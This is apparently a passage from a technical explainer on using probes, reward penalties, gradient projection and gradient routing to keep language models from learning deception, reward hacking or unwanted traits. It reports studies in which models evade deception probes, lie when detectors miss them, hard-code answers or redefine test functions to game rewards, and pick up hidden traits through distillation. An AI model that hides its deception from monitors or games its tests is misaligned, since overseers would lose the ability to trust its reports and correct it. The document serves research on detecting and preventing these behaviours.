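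Permanently deleting red was harder, because setting the weights of the first coordinate to zero also destroyed cyan, its opposite, which lay at the other end of the same axis. Fraser and Wielopolski had to add loss terms that kept other colours away from that axis. Deletion then raised the error on red by 0.343 and left cyan intact. These results come from the most selective networks on a shortlist drawn from each group of 60. Selectivity was measured by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it (R²). Across seeds, this was 0.95 ± 0.02 for removal from the activations and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion, where some networks fell below 0.1.

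Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tried the method on a language model, and it is far harder to label whether an answer is deceptive than whether a colour is red. They propose labelling whole passages and pulling every token in them weakly toward the anchor. They hope the relevant tokens will accumulate there because they occur more often in labelled passages. Anchoring also has to begin early in training, while representations are still forming, so it would suit pretraining better than fine-tuning a finished model.

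## Using a probe's score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a trainer can subtract a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. The score is then treated as a number, like a human rater's score, and no gradient passes through the probe. Researchers disagree about how much safer this is than a penalty whose gradient passes through it.

### What the gradient contains

For a prompt x, let R(x, y) be the task reward of response y, p(x, y) the probe's score and λ the strength of the penalty. Leaving out the KL term, training maximises

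$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\, p(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose first that the score depends only on the text, as it does when a frozen copy of the model supplies the activations. The weights θ then appear only in π_θ. Because ∇π_θ equals π_θ∇log π_θ, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - \lambda\, p(x,y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big]$$

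The only derivative on the right-hand side is that of the text's log-probability. It is multiplied by a factor that includes the probe's score and determines how strongly training makes a sampled response more or less likely.

If the probe runs on the activations of the model being trained, p also depends on θ, and the full derivative has a second term, −λE[∇p], the counterpart of the ∇z term in a probe penalty. Standard policy-gradient training omits this term because it treats every reward as a constant. Suppose a small change u to the weights alters the activations but not the probability of any response. Then u·∇log π_θ is zero for every response, so a plain gradient step has no component along u, whatever the probe's scores, while the gradient of a penalty differentiated through the probe could have one.

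*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for policy-gradient methods in general. It concludes that a probe penalty in the reward gives the model an incentive to change what it writes, but no separate incentive to disguise its activations.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The difference, which many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, is the response's advantage. Its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. In an invented example with four responses to one programming problem and λ = 1, the average reward is 0.425.

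| Response | Task reward | Probe score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution that passes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.475 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.525 |
| Cheating solution with a high score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| Cheating solution with a low score | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.375 |

Training makes the third response less likely, as the trainer intended. But it reinforces the fourth almost as strongly as the honest solution, and it discourages the honest failure most of all.

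### Selection is also optimisation

Critics of the argument reply that selecting among outputs by their probe score still optimises against the probe, even though no gradient flows through it. Reinforcement learning is meant for goals that have no usable gradient, which is how models can learn to pass unit tests. Since the activations produce the text, any update that makes a selected response more likely also changes the activations.

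Training can reinforce responses that cheat without raising the probe's score, even if they are very rare at the start. Suppose they make up one in 10,000 responses. A run of 400 steps with 256 responses per step samples about 100,000 responses, so it will probably include about ten of them. Each one gets a large advantage, which makes similar responses more common in later batches.

The critics are right that the proof covers less than it seems to. It excludes one route to a lower score, but it does not show how often training will find another. That depends on how much the undetected behaviour pays, how rare it is at first, and how far the model may move from its starting point. For a frozen probe, the exponential tilt derived earlier combines all three. If training reaches its optimum, then for any two responses to the same prompt,

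$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{cheating})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{cheating})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta R - \lambda\,\Delta p}{\beta}\right)$$

where ΔR is the extra task reward from cheating and Δp is the extra probe score. Take a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, so that ΔR = 1, and a form of cheating that raises the probe's score by only 0.3. If the starting odds are 1 to 10,000, the share of cheating among the two responses ends up as follows.

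| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 99% | 10% |
| λ = 2 | 23% | 0.5% |

Doubling either coefficient makes a large difference because both are inside an exponential. If λΔp is greater than ΔR, training makes cheating less common than it was at the start, whatever the value of β. If Δp is zero, changing λ has no effect on cheating, and only the KL penalty limits it.

### Lie detectors in preference labelling

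*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides evidence for the critics' point. The detector in their experiment influences only the labels on a fixed dataset, so neither gradients nor changes in the trained model's activations could affect it.

Their dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that the facts directly contradict. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an assistant about rumours of a problem, and the deceptive answer denies an incident that appears in the assistant's notes. Cundy and Gleave trained a linear lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the examples. They then simulated raters who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With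 these values, the simulated raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. (For detected lies, Cundy and Gleave give a figure of about 5%, but their formula gives 12%.)

The result depended mainly on the training algorithm and the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. With GRPO, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive when the detector caught 95% of lies, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. Deception rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. DPO was much less sensitive to the true positive rate. With DPO, 15% of the model's answers were deceptive when the detector caught 82% of lies, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

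Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several new answers to every question and learns from a reward model which of them score well, so it can find the lies that the detector would miss. DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per question. The DPO models' rate of lying roughly followed how often the raters preferred lies overall, which suggests that the models learned the raters' average preference and not the detector's weaknesses. Consistent with their explanation, a more accurate reward model generally made the GRPO models more deceptive.

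The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO produced around 90% undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. The formula predicts this pattern, but the starting model had already learned honesty, and a KL penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has.

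Many lies from the deceptive GRPO model still scored well above truthful answers, but just below the threshold that Cundy and Gleave had used for labelling. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A penalty proportional to the score would reduce the reward for these lies even though they fall below the threshold.

### The Obfuscation Atlas

Taufeeque and colleagues include the probe's score in the reward, in an environment that rewards deception. The model has to write a short Python function and can see the test that determines its reward. In one task, the function must return the sum of the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and the test checks whether the answer for n = 2 is 28. A function that always returns 28 passes. The researchers hold back further tests that show whether the function works for other inputs. They also penalise long answers,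 so hard-coding the expected result earns the most reward.

The researchers trained their probes on true and false statements in chat and on a more varied collection of deceptive conversations from earlier research. They left out programming examples because they assumed that a trainer would not know in advance what form deception would take. After each statement or conversation, they added a question about whether the model had been truthful, followed by the answer "Yes". A linear probe learned to predict from the activation at "Yes" whether that answer was true. Before reinforcement learning, these probes separated honest from hard-coded solutions very well.

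To classify the results, Taufeeque and colleagues scored each response twice with the same probe, once on the trained model's activations and once on the original model's. The second score shows whether the text would still have triggered the probe if the model's internals had not changed.

| Outcome | Hard-codes the answer | Probe on trained model | Probe on original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | No | Low | Low |
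| Blatant deception | Yes | High | High |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Low | High |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Low | Low |

An obfuscated policy typically adds a justification for the hard-coded answer, so that the text no longer registers as deceptive, even in the original model. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that the penalty encouraged only this form of evasion, as the gradient argument predicts. Someone reading the function can still see that the answer is hard-coded, but a trainer who looks only at the probe's scores would think the model was honest.

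Stronger penalties made honest policies more common. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a large enough probe penalty, training reliably produced honest policies in all four models studied, which included versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with 12 to 70 billion parameters. When both coefficients were high enough, the models also passed the full set of tests about as often as models trained without an incentive to hard-code, so the penalties had not simply prevented learning.

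Both coefficients only have meaning relative to the size of the task reward, so 0.1 is not a general recommendation. The tasks also involve writing short functions, which a capable model can often do honestly. On harder problems, ΔR is larger because honest attempts fail more often. A longer run also has more chances to sample a rare response that the probe misses.

### Representation drift

Taufeeque and colleagues observed obfuscated activations even after ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe penalty. The general deception probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 before training and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards. At 0.38, which is worse than chance, the probe tended to rate honest solutions as more deceptive than hard-coded ones. General probes fitted after training also did badly.

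Hard-coding was still linearly readable after training, but no longer along the direction for deception in general. A fresh probe trained on examples of hard-coding from the task itself separated the two kinds of solution with an AUROC of 1.00. The models also endorsed hard-coding as acceptable more often, in 45 to 65% of responses after training, compared with 10 to 40% before.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore interpret the drift as a change of belief. In their view, after many rewards for hard-coding, the model represents it as a legitimate way to program, so a probe for dishonesty has less to detect. This explanation fits the evidence well, since evading one probe would not require the model's outputs to endorse hard-coding more often. It also means that an old probe can become useless in a run that never trained against it. A fall in the probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence of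 evasion unless there is a comparison run without the penalty.

Adding the penalty did not increase the drift, and retraining the probes during the run had little effect on how often the policies were honest. In the experiments of Libon and colleagues, where the gradient passed through the probe, retraining determined whether the penalty worked at all. One would expect this difference if a penalty in the reward puts much less direct pressure on the activations than a gradient through the probe does.

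### A benchmark for reward hacking

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, dispute part of this account. They study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that give 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A response can hack this reward by redefining the function that runs the tests. Without a monitor, all ten training runs on the standard problems ended in hacking.

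In earlier experiments with the same loophole, a penalty based on a linear probe prevented hacking in all three runs, even though the probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, made by flipping some of the true labels at random, one of three runs ended in hacking. One possible explanation suggested was that the probe detected something that comes before the hack, which would make it more useful than its accuracy implied.

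Wong and colleagues ran each method ten times and found that most runs with a simple probe penalty still ended in hacking. The earlier experiments used a different number of runs, but the difference in the probe's training data probably matters more. The earlier probe learned from hacked solutions to the same kind of problem, while the new one learned from other kinds of data, as a probe must if the trainer does not know about the loophole. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacked solutions from their own environment, it suppressed hacking again.

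They also found that simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real probes and language model judges of equal or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so a model could not learn to exploit them, whereas a real probe makes the same mistakes on the same kinds of text. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will work as a reward.

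Wong and colleagues' reward values also show when hacking earns less than honest attempts under an imperfect monitor. A hacked solution earns 3.5 points but loses 3 if the monitor flags it, so with a 90% accurate monitor it earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points, plus 3 if it succeeds, and loses 3 in the 10% of cases where the monitor wrongly flags it. If the model solves a share q of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 3q on average. At the 35% that they assume, this is 1.25, more than hacking earns. The two strategies earn the same at q = 20%, which is also the model's starting success rate on the standard problems. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so hacking still earns more on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time.

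This calculation suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, and they did. When the starting success rate was 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and hacking began later. Penalties that made up a larger share of the total reward also prevented more hacking. But at the strongest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and twice the size of the correctness reward, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

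Wong and colleagues disagree with Taufeeque and colleagues about the activations. They define drift as the probe's score on the trained model minus its score on the original model for the same text. Scores range from 0 to 1, and drift averaged −0.24 in the runs with a simple probe penalty. When the models first began to hack, they wrote text that the probe would not have flagged on the original model either. The drift came later, once hacking was common. Wong and colleagues conclude that a penalty in the reward is enough to change a model's activations in ways that evade the probe.

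Drift that comes after hacking could still be the change of belief that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, but Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty contributed. They also tried *screening*, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Some screened runs learned to hack but showed no drift, so in this environment learning to hack did not by itself lower the probe's scores. The drift was also larger where the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.24).

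The gradient argument is compatible with this finding, because it shows only that no term in the update directly rewards different activations for the same text. Reinforcing low-scoring responses changes weights that also determine the activations on other texts, and these side effects may change the probe's scores. Other studies reward a model directly for escaping detection, so their results are weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which an honest response can also earn a high reward.

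Wong and colleagues then tested their improvements on two other flawed tasks. In the first, medical conversations, the reward favoured agreeing with the patient. The simple probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy, but screening, a lower threshold and easier questions together reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of training without the flaw. In the second, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward favoured the number of facts over their accuracy. The improved probe method reduced hallucination by only 9 points, because the probe caught only about 30% of the hallucinations that emerged during training. A stronger language model judge reduced it by 86 points.

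### Feature rewards and the frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had better results with probes for hallucination. Their setting was easier, because they used the probes to teach a model to hallucinate less and nothing else in the reward favoured false claims. They used probes because checking a claim in a long answer otherwise requires a person or a large model with web search, which is too expensive for every response in reinforcement learning. The model's own activations often indicate whether a claim is doubtful even when the text does not.

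The model is Gemma-3-12B-IT, and the prompts ask for long factual answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search and trained four probes on its verdicts. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When it flags a claim, the model receives a separate prompt in which it can keep the claim, retract it or correct it. The last two probes grade the retractions and corrections, and only their scores enter the reward:

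$$r = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times p_{\text{probe}}$$

The original Gemma model judges the first two factors by reading the text. Because the scores are multiplied, a high probe score cannot make up for poor writing. A correction with a probe score of 0.95 and a legibility of 0.1 earns at most 0.095, while a readable and relevant one with a probe score of 0.6 earns 0.6. This makes it harder for the model being trained to earn a reward with odd text that happens to get a high probe score.

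The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new response. The score therefore depends only on the text, so the trained model cannot raise the score by representing the same text differently. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, gives the frozen copy as the reason no gradient can flow through the probes, but standard policy-gradient training sends no gradient through the reward even without a frozen copy. The method requires running a second model during training, and text that misleads the probe on the original model is still rewarded.

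After 360 training steps, the trained model together with its monitoring system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Without the probes, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from the repaired claims themselves. For each flagged claim, the system sampled 32 possible repairs and used the probes to choose among them. Even with the untrained model, the effect of inserted repairs on later text reduced hallucinations by about 25%. The 10% figure is therefore the better estimate of what training alone taught the model about writing factual answers.

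The training had few visible side effects. The model made as many factual claims per answer as before, about 63, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. Gemini rated the trained model's answers above the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, and most benchmark scores hardly changed. However, Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and measured the final hallucination rate, so any systematic error in its fact-checking would affect both. Prasad and colleagues audited its verdicts by hand to reduce this risk.

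They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. When the probes chose among 32 candidate repairs, the success rate was essentially the same whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. This test used a single training run, but it shows that a probe can still work after a model has been trained for 360 steps to improve the probe's score. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the model could change its behaviour more easily than its representations. That is plausible here, because the model can always earn a good score honestly by retracting a claim it has low confidence in. In the biography task of Wong and colleagues, by contrast, false details earned more reward than accuracy did.

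Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search as the source of rewards, compared with $3,818 with the probes.

### Subtracting a concept from a preference reward

The same idea works for rewards that come from human or model preferences. Bhalla and colleagues replace the reward r by

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where s estimates log c(x, y), the concept's term in the earlier decomposition. It can be a probe's logit, the strength of an SAE feature or the projection on a steering direction. Putting r′ into the formula for the best possible policy gives

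$$\pi'(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; c(x,y)^{-\lambda/\beta}$$

If the original reward contains log c with coefficient 1, λ = 1 cancels it exactly. A larger λ penalises the concept, and a negative λ strengthens it. A trainer therefore has to know roughly how much the reward favours flattery to remove that preference without also teaching the model to be rude.

DPO has no explicit reward to subtract from, but the correction can enter its loss. DPO assumes that raters choose y_c over y_r with probability σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r)). If the policy should learn only r′, then r equals r′ + λs, and in DPO the policy represents r′ as βρ(y) plus a term that is the same for both responses. The loss becomes

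$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)] + \lambda[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

Bhalla and colleagues compare their correction to an earlier loss that uses response length in place of s to keep DPO from making responses longer.

The plus sign has the intended effect on the gradient, although it looks wrong at first. With λ = 1, a pair whose chosen response scores 2 points higher for flattery starts with a gradient factor of σ(−2), or 0.12, instead of the usual 0.5, because flattery already explains the raters' choice. If the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the factor is 0.88. At the start of training, the correction therefore reweights the pairs, giving less weight to those in which the concept could explain the preference and more to those in which raters preferred the response with less of the concept.

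As with other reweighting, the starting model can compute the scores in advance, so they cannot change during training. DPO also samples no new responses, which might exploit errors in the scores.

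## Projecting concept directions out of the gradient

Gradient projection made almost no difference to whether a language model learned a trait, even though removing the trait's direction from the gradient looks like the most direct way to keep the model from learning it while it learns everything else.

### The formula

Let g be the push that training gives (the negative gradient) and v a unit vector along the concept. The projected push is

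$$\tilde g = g - (g^\top v)\,v$$

g·v is the size of the push along v, and subtracting (g·v)v from g leaves a push at right angles to v. In the toy batch, the mean push is (1, 1) and the trait lies along (0, 1), so projection gives (1, 0), the push the trainer wanted. Projection has no strength setting to tune, unlike a penalty.

To remove several directions, the trainer puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and computes

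$$\tilde g = g - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top g$$

The inverse matters when the directions are not at right angles to each other, because subtracting them one at a time can then bring back part of a direction already removed.

Projection removes exactly the push along the trait only if the trainer has the exact trait direction. Suppose the update is (1, 1), with the task on the first axis and the trait on the second, and the trainer estimates the trait direction as (0.6, 0.8), which is 37 degrees off. The push along this estimate is 1.4, so projection subtracts (0.84, 1.12) and leaves (0.16, −0.12). The trait no longer grows, but projection has also removed 84% of the push along the task. A better estimate of (0.1, 0.995) leaves (0.89, −0.09), which removes only 11% of the task push.

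The other danger is that the trait also lies outside the direction being projected out. If a third coordinate also carries the trait, with a push of 0.5, the mean push becomes (1, 1, 0.5), and projecting out the second coordinate leaves (1, 0, 0.5). Let a and b be the second and third coordinates, and let the strength of the trait in the model's output be y = a + 0.5b, with a target of 1. With a squared-error loss of (1 − y)²/2, the pushes on a and b are r and 0.5r, where r = 1 − y is the remaining error. Ordinary training raises y at a rate of 1.25r, and projected training raises it at 0.25r. The trait therefore takes five times as long to learn with projection, but y still ends at 1.

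The same argument holds for any fixed direction v in weight space. Projected gradient descent never changes the weights' component along v, so it is ordinary training with that component frozen. A model with billions of weights can usually reach a low loss by changing the other components.

### Activation gradients and weight gradients

To project out a direction v in activation space, such as a persona vector, the trainer replaces the gradient g_t at each token with its projected version at one layer, then continues the backward pass from there. Weights above that layer receive their usual gradients, while weights below it receive gradients that leave out the effect of moving the activation along v.

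For a weight matrix that writes straight into the activation, this gives a firm guarantee. If h = Wx, the push on W is the product g xᵀ, and after projection it is

$$\Delta W \propto (I - vv^\top)\, g\, x^\top$$

Every column of this matrix is orthogonal to v, so a plain gradient step cannot change the component of W's output along v, whatever the input.

This guarantee does not extend to weights further down, because their effect on the activation passes through the matrix product J_j J_iᵀ described earlier. Suppose this product has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the second coordinate is the trait. The projected push (1, 0) then moves the activation by (1, 0.5), compared with (1.5, 1.5) without projection. A third of the movement along the trait remains, even though the projected gradient at the activation had no component along it.

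In a language model, the mixing also happens across tokens. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the activation at one token changes in response to the gradients at every token in the sequence. They also took single gradient steps on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that the actual change in the activations was positively related to the direction indicated by the activation gradient, but far from identical to it.

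A trainer can instead project a direction in weight space out of the weight gradient. This direction might come from the difference between two fine-tuned models, or from the average gradient on examples of the trait. With plain gradient descent, the weights then don't move along that direction. But the trait may still change, because the network's behaviour is a nonlinear function of all its weights.

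### How Adam can undo a projection

These guarantees assume that the optimiser follows the gradient it receives, but Adam rescales it weight by weight:

$$\Delta\theta_k = -\eta\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{s_k}+\epsilon}$$

where m_k is a running average of the gradient for weight k, s_k is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a different number, which changes the direction of the step. Suppose a model has two weights, the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a training example pushes only the second weight, by 1. Projection turns (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.36), which has no component along the trait. Adam's first step divides each coordinate by its own size, giving (−1, 1) before multiplying by the learning rate, and this has a component of 0.2 along the trait. In other cases the component is negative, so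 Adam can move the weights either toward or away from the trait after projection.

Adam also amplifies whatever gradient an imperfect projection leaves behind. Suppose a weight mainly affects the trait, and projecting out a slightly wrong direction leaves 5% of the weight's usual gradient. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. As these averages adjust, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the weight again moves about as fast as before. The projection would have to remove the gradient entirely to prevent this.

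Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same rescaling in a related method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They computed Adam's estimate of each gradient's size from the unmodified gradient, so reducing the gradient also reduced the step. For directions in weight space, a trainer can also apply the projection to the step Adam produces.

### Removing and reversing the "evil" direction

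Grant and colleagues tested projection on its own, with no other defence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,700 conversations in which the assistant gives malicious advice, such as recommending manipulation to someone who asks how to help others become more open-minded. At the output of all 28 layers and at every token, they changed the component of the push along the persona vector for "evil". With s = g·v, they used three changes:

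$$\begin{aligned}
\text{remove:}\quad & \tilde g = g - s\,v\\
\text{force against the trait:}\quad & \tilde g = g - s\,v - |s|\,v\\
\text{force towards the trait:}\quad & \tilde g = g - s\,v + |s|\,v
\end{aligned}$$

After one pass through the data (147 updates), each model answered each of 20 questions ten times. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Grant and colleagues repeated the runs on harmless data, which does not teach the trait.

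| Component along the persona vector | Trait, "evil" data | Coherence, "evil" data | Trait, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 89.4 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 89.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced against the trait | 0.5 | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| Forced towards the trait | 96.1 | 31.0 | 97.7 |

Projection had no measurable effect on the trait. Reversing the component almost eliminated the trait but moderately reduced coherence. Forcing the component towards the trait made the model "evil" even when the training data was harmless, although the answers were often incoherent (the coherence score was 47.5 on that data). The same three changes along a random direction left the trait score between 90.2 and 91.8, so the effects are specific to the persona vector.

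The two forced versions are much stronger interventions than removal because they give every push the same sign. Suppose one token pushes along v by +2 and another by −1.5, for an average of +0.25. Removal brings this average to zero. Forcing against the trait changes the pushes to −2 and −1.5, for an average of −1.75, which is seven times the original average and in the opposite direction. Real pushes also largely cancel. In the untrained model, the average cosine between the push and the persona vector at layer 20 was only 0.012. The forced versions prevent this cancellation and so add pressure that is not in the data.

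This pressure continues throughout training, as it does with the linear probe penalty discussed earlier. When Grant and colleagues forced the component against the trait for three passes through the data, using an earlier version of the persona vector, the loss first fell to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61. The activations' average position along the vector went from −22.8 to −859.8, whereas ordinary training on the "evil" data moved it only to −16.8. The final model's trait score was zero, but so was its coherence. Forcing the component towards the trait began to destabilise the model within the first pass. Neither version is a usable training method, but the one-pass results show that pushes along this direction can cause or prevent the trait.

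### Does training find another route?

Goodfire predicted in its essay that plain projection would fail. If the data require a concept, the company argues, a model whose gradient lacks one direction for it "will find a new way to express that concept". In the pirate-text example, projecting out the pirate directions fails because the model learns to talk like a pirate by other means. *Shifting the Gradient*, co-written by two Goodfire researchers, tests this claim.

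The result agrees with the prediction, but it does not show that the model took a detour. The trait may have been spread over several directions from the start, like the third coordinate in the toy batch, in which case training continued along the remaining ones. The activations may also have moved along the persona vector despite the projection, because of shared weights or Adam, which Grant and colleagues used. Measuring how far the projected model's activations moved along the vector could separate these explanations. If they moved about as far as in ordinary training, the projection failed to block that movement, but if they did not move and the model was still "evil", the trait must lie elsewhere.

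Goodfire expects projection to fail "eventually", which suggests that it might at least delay the trait. Here it had failed by the end of a single pass, but both scores were close to the top of the scale by then, so an earlier delay would not show in the final numbers.

Nadaf removed a set of directions from the weight gradient and still did not prevent emergent misalignment, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to one vector. Neither experiment rules out that projecting out many more directions would work, but each additional direction removed makes task performance more likely to suffer, as it did with the inaccurate estimate in the toy batch.

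The more basic problem is that projection leaves the remaining error r in place, and r pushes on both a and b. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says the company's methods aim to reshape the loss landscape so that the gradient no longer points towards the unwanted concept, rather than to block updates that do. If something other than the weights supplied the trait during training, r would be zero and would not push along a, b or any other route.

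### Projection against forgetting

Projection has a better record in continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced Gradient Episodic Memory, which keeps some examples from the old tasks. If the push from the new task would raise the loss on the old examples, the method corrects it. With one old task, whose own push is g_old, the correction is

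$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}\; g_{\text{old}} \qquad \text{whenever } g^\top g_{\text{old}} < 0$$

For example, if the new task's update is (1, −0.5) and the old task's is (0, 1), the corrected update is (1, 0). Later methods stored the directions that mattered for the old tasks and removed every new gradient's components along them, whether positive or negative.

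The formula is nearly the same as for concepts, but here the researcher wants training to find another route, so that the network learns the new task fully without disturbing the old one. Forgetting the old task doesn't help the network fit the new data; it is a side effect of sharing weights. Projection should therefore suit traits that are also side effects, meaning that the model could fit its data just as well without them. The "evil" conversations are a hard case because a model cannot imitate malicious answers without producing malice.

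### STIFLE

Subliminal learning produces the kind of trait better suited to projection. Cloud and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up that model's traits from unrelated data, provided both started from the same weights. For example, when a teacher model prompted to love owls generates sequences of numbers, a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls. Filtering the data for mentions of owls does not prevent this, and most defences require someone to know which trait to look for.

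Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method called STIFLE that estimates the trait's direction without knowing what the trait is. One teacher generates m datasets for different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune the same base model on each of them separately. This gives m weight updates Δ_j, with mean Δ̄. Their spread is the scatter matrix

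$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top$$

and the estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

The idea is that the teacher's trait is present to about the same degree in every dataset, whereas the skills involved vary more from task to task. Suppose the updates from four datasets have components of 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait, and 1, 1, 5 and 5 along some skill at right angles to it. The mean update is (1, 3), which points mostly along the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4, and the two sets of components are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance. This gives (100, 0.75), which points almost exactly along the trait.

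Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill, its strength doesn't vary with the strength of any skill, and the task-specific parts of the updates average out. Their proof also allows at most m − 2 shared skill directions, where m is the number of updates. They used nine updates for each estimate, so the limit was seven, which seems low for tasks as different as coding and summarising the news.

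The removal step is a projection of the finished update Δ:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta^\top \hat u)\,\hat u$$

At α = 1 this removes the whole component along û. Egan and colleagues tested it on preferences for various animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten tasks that included number sequences, lists of names, code and mathematical reasoning. They estimated each direction from nine tasks and removed it from the update for the tenth. On the tasks where they measured performance, some value of α between 0 and 1 suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance.

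From about α = 1, the preference came back and performance dropped sharply, although subtracting more than the whole component moves the weights to the far side of the base model, where one might expect indifference or dislike. At still higher values, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, and beyond about 8 it became incoherent. Egan and colleagues use this behavior to identify the trait. It also shows that subtracting more along û does not steadily reduce the preference, so the choice of α matters.

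To choose α, the trainer must identify the trait and build a test for it, so only the search for the direction is unsupervised. The method also always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. All the evidence comes from one model and from animal preferences that the same prompt instilled for every task, which makes the assumption of consistency more likely to hold.

STIFLE probably also benefits from its timing. It removes the direction once, after fine-tuning has finished, so no later updates can restore the trait by another route. When each gradient is projected during the run, later updates can compensate for what was removed from earlier ones, which may be why that method left the "evil" persona intact.

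### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, accepts that the model will learn the concept and controls which weights learn it. The trainer sets aside a small group of weights, θ_F, for the unwanted concept and keeps the rest, θ_R, for everything else. For an example that carries the concept, the update is

$$\Delta\theta_R = 0, \qquad \Delta\theta_F = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}\ell$$

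After training, the trainer sets θ_F to zero. Gradient descent doesn't have to work around an obstacle, because it can easily lower the loss by updating θ_F. The method also requires labels for only some of the examples and doesn't require a concept direction.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) improved the method for pretraining. The original version masked activation gradients, which also distorted the gradients of earlier layers and still let some of the concept into θ_R. On examples labelled as containing the concept, the new version computes all the gradients normally and then sets those for θ_R to zero. On a sample of examples known to lack the concept, it switches θ_F off in the forward pass so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other examples update both groups of parameters.

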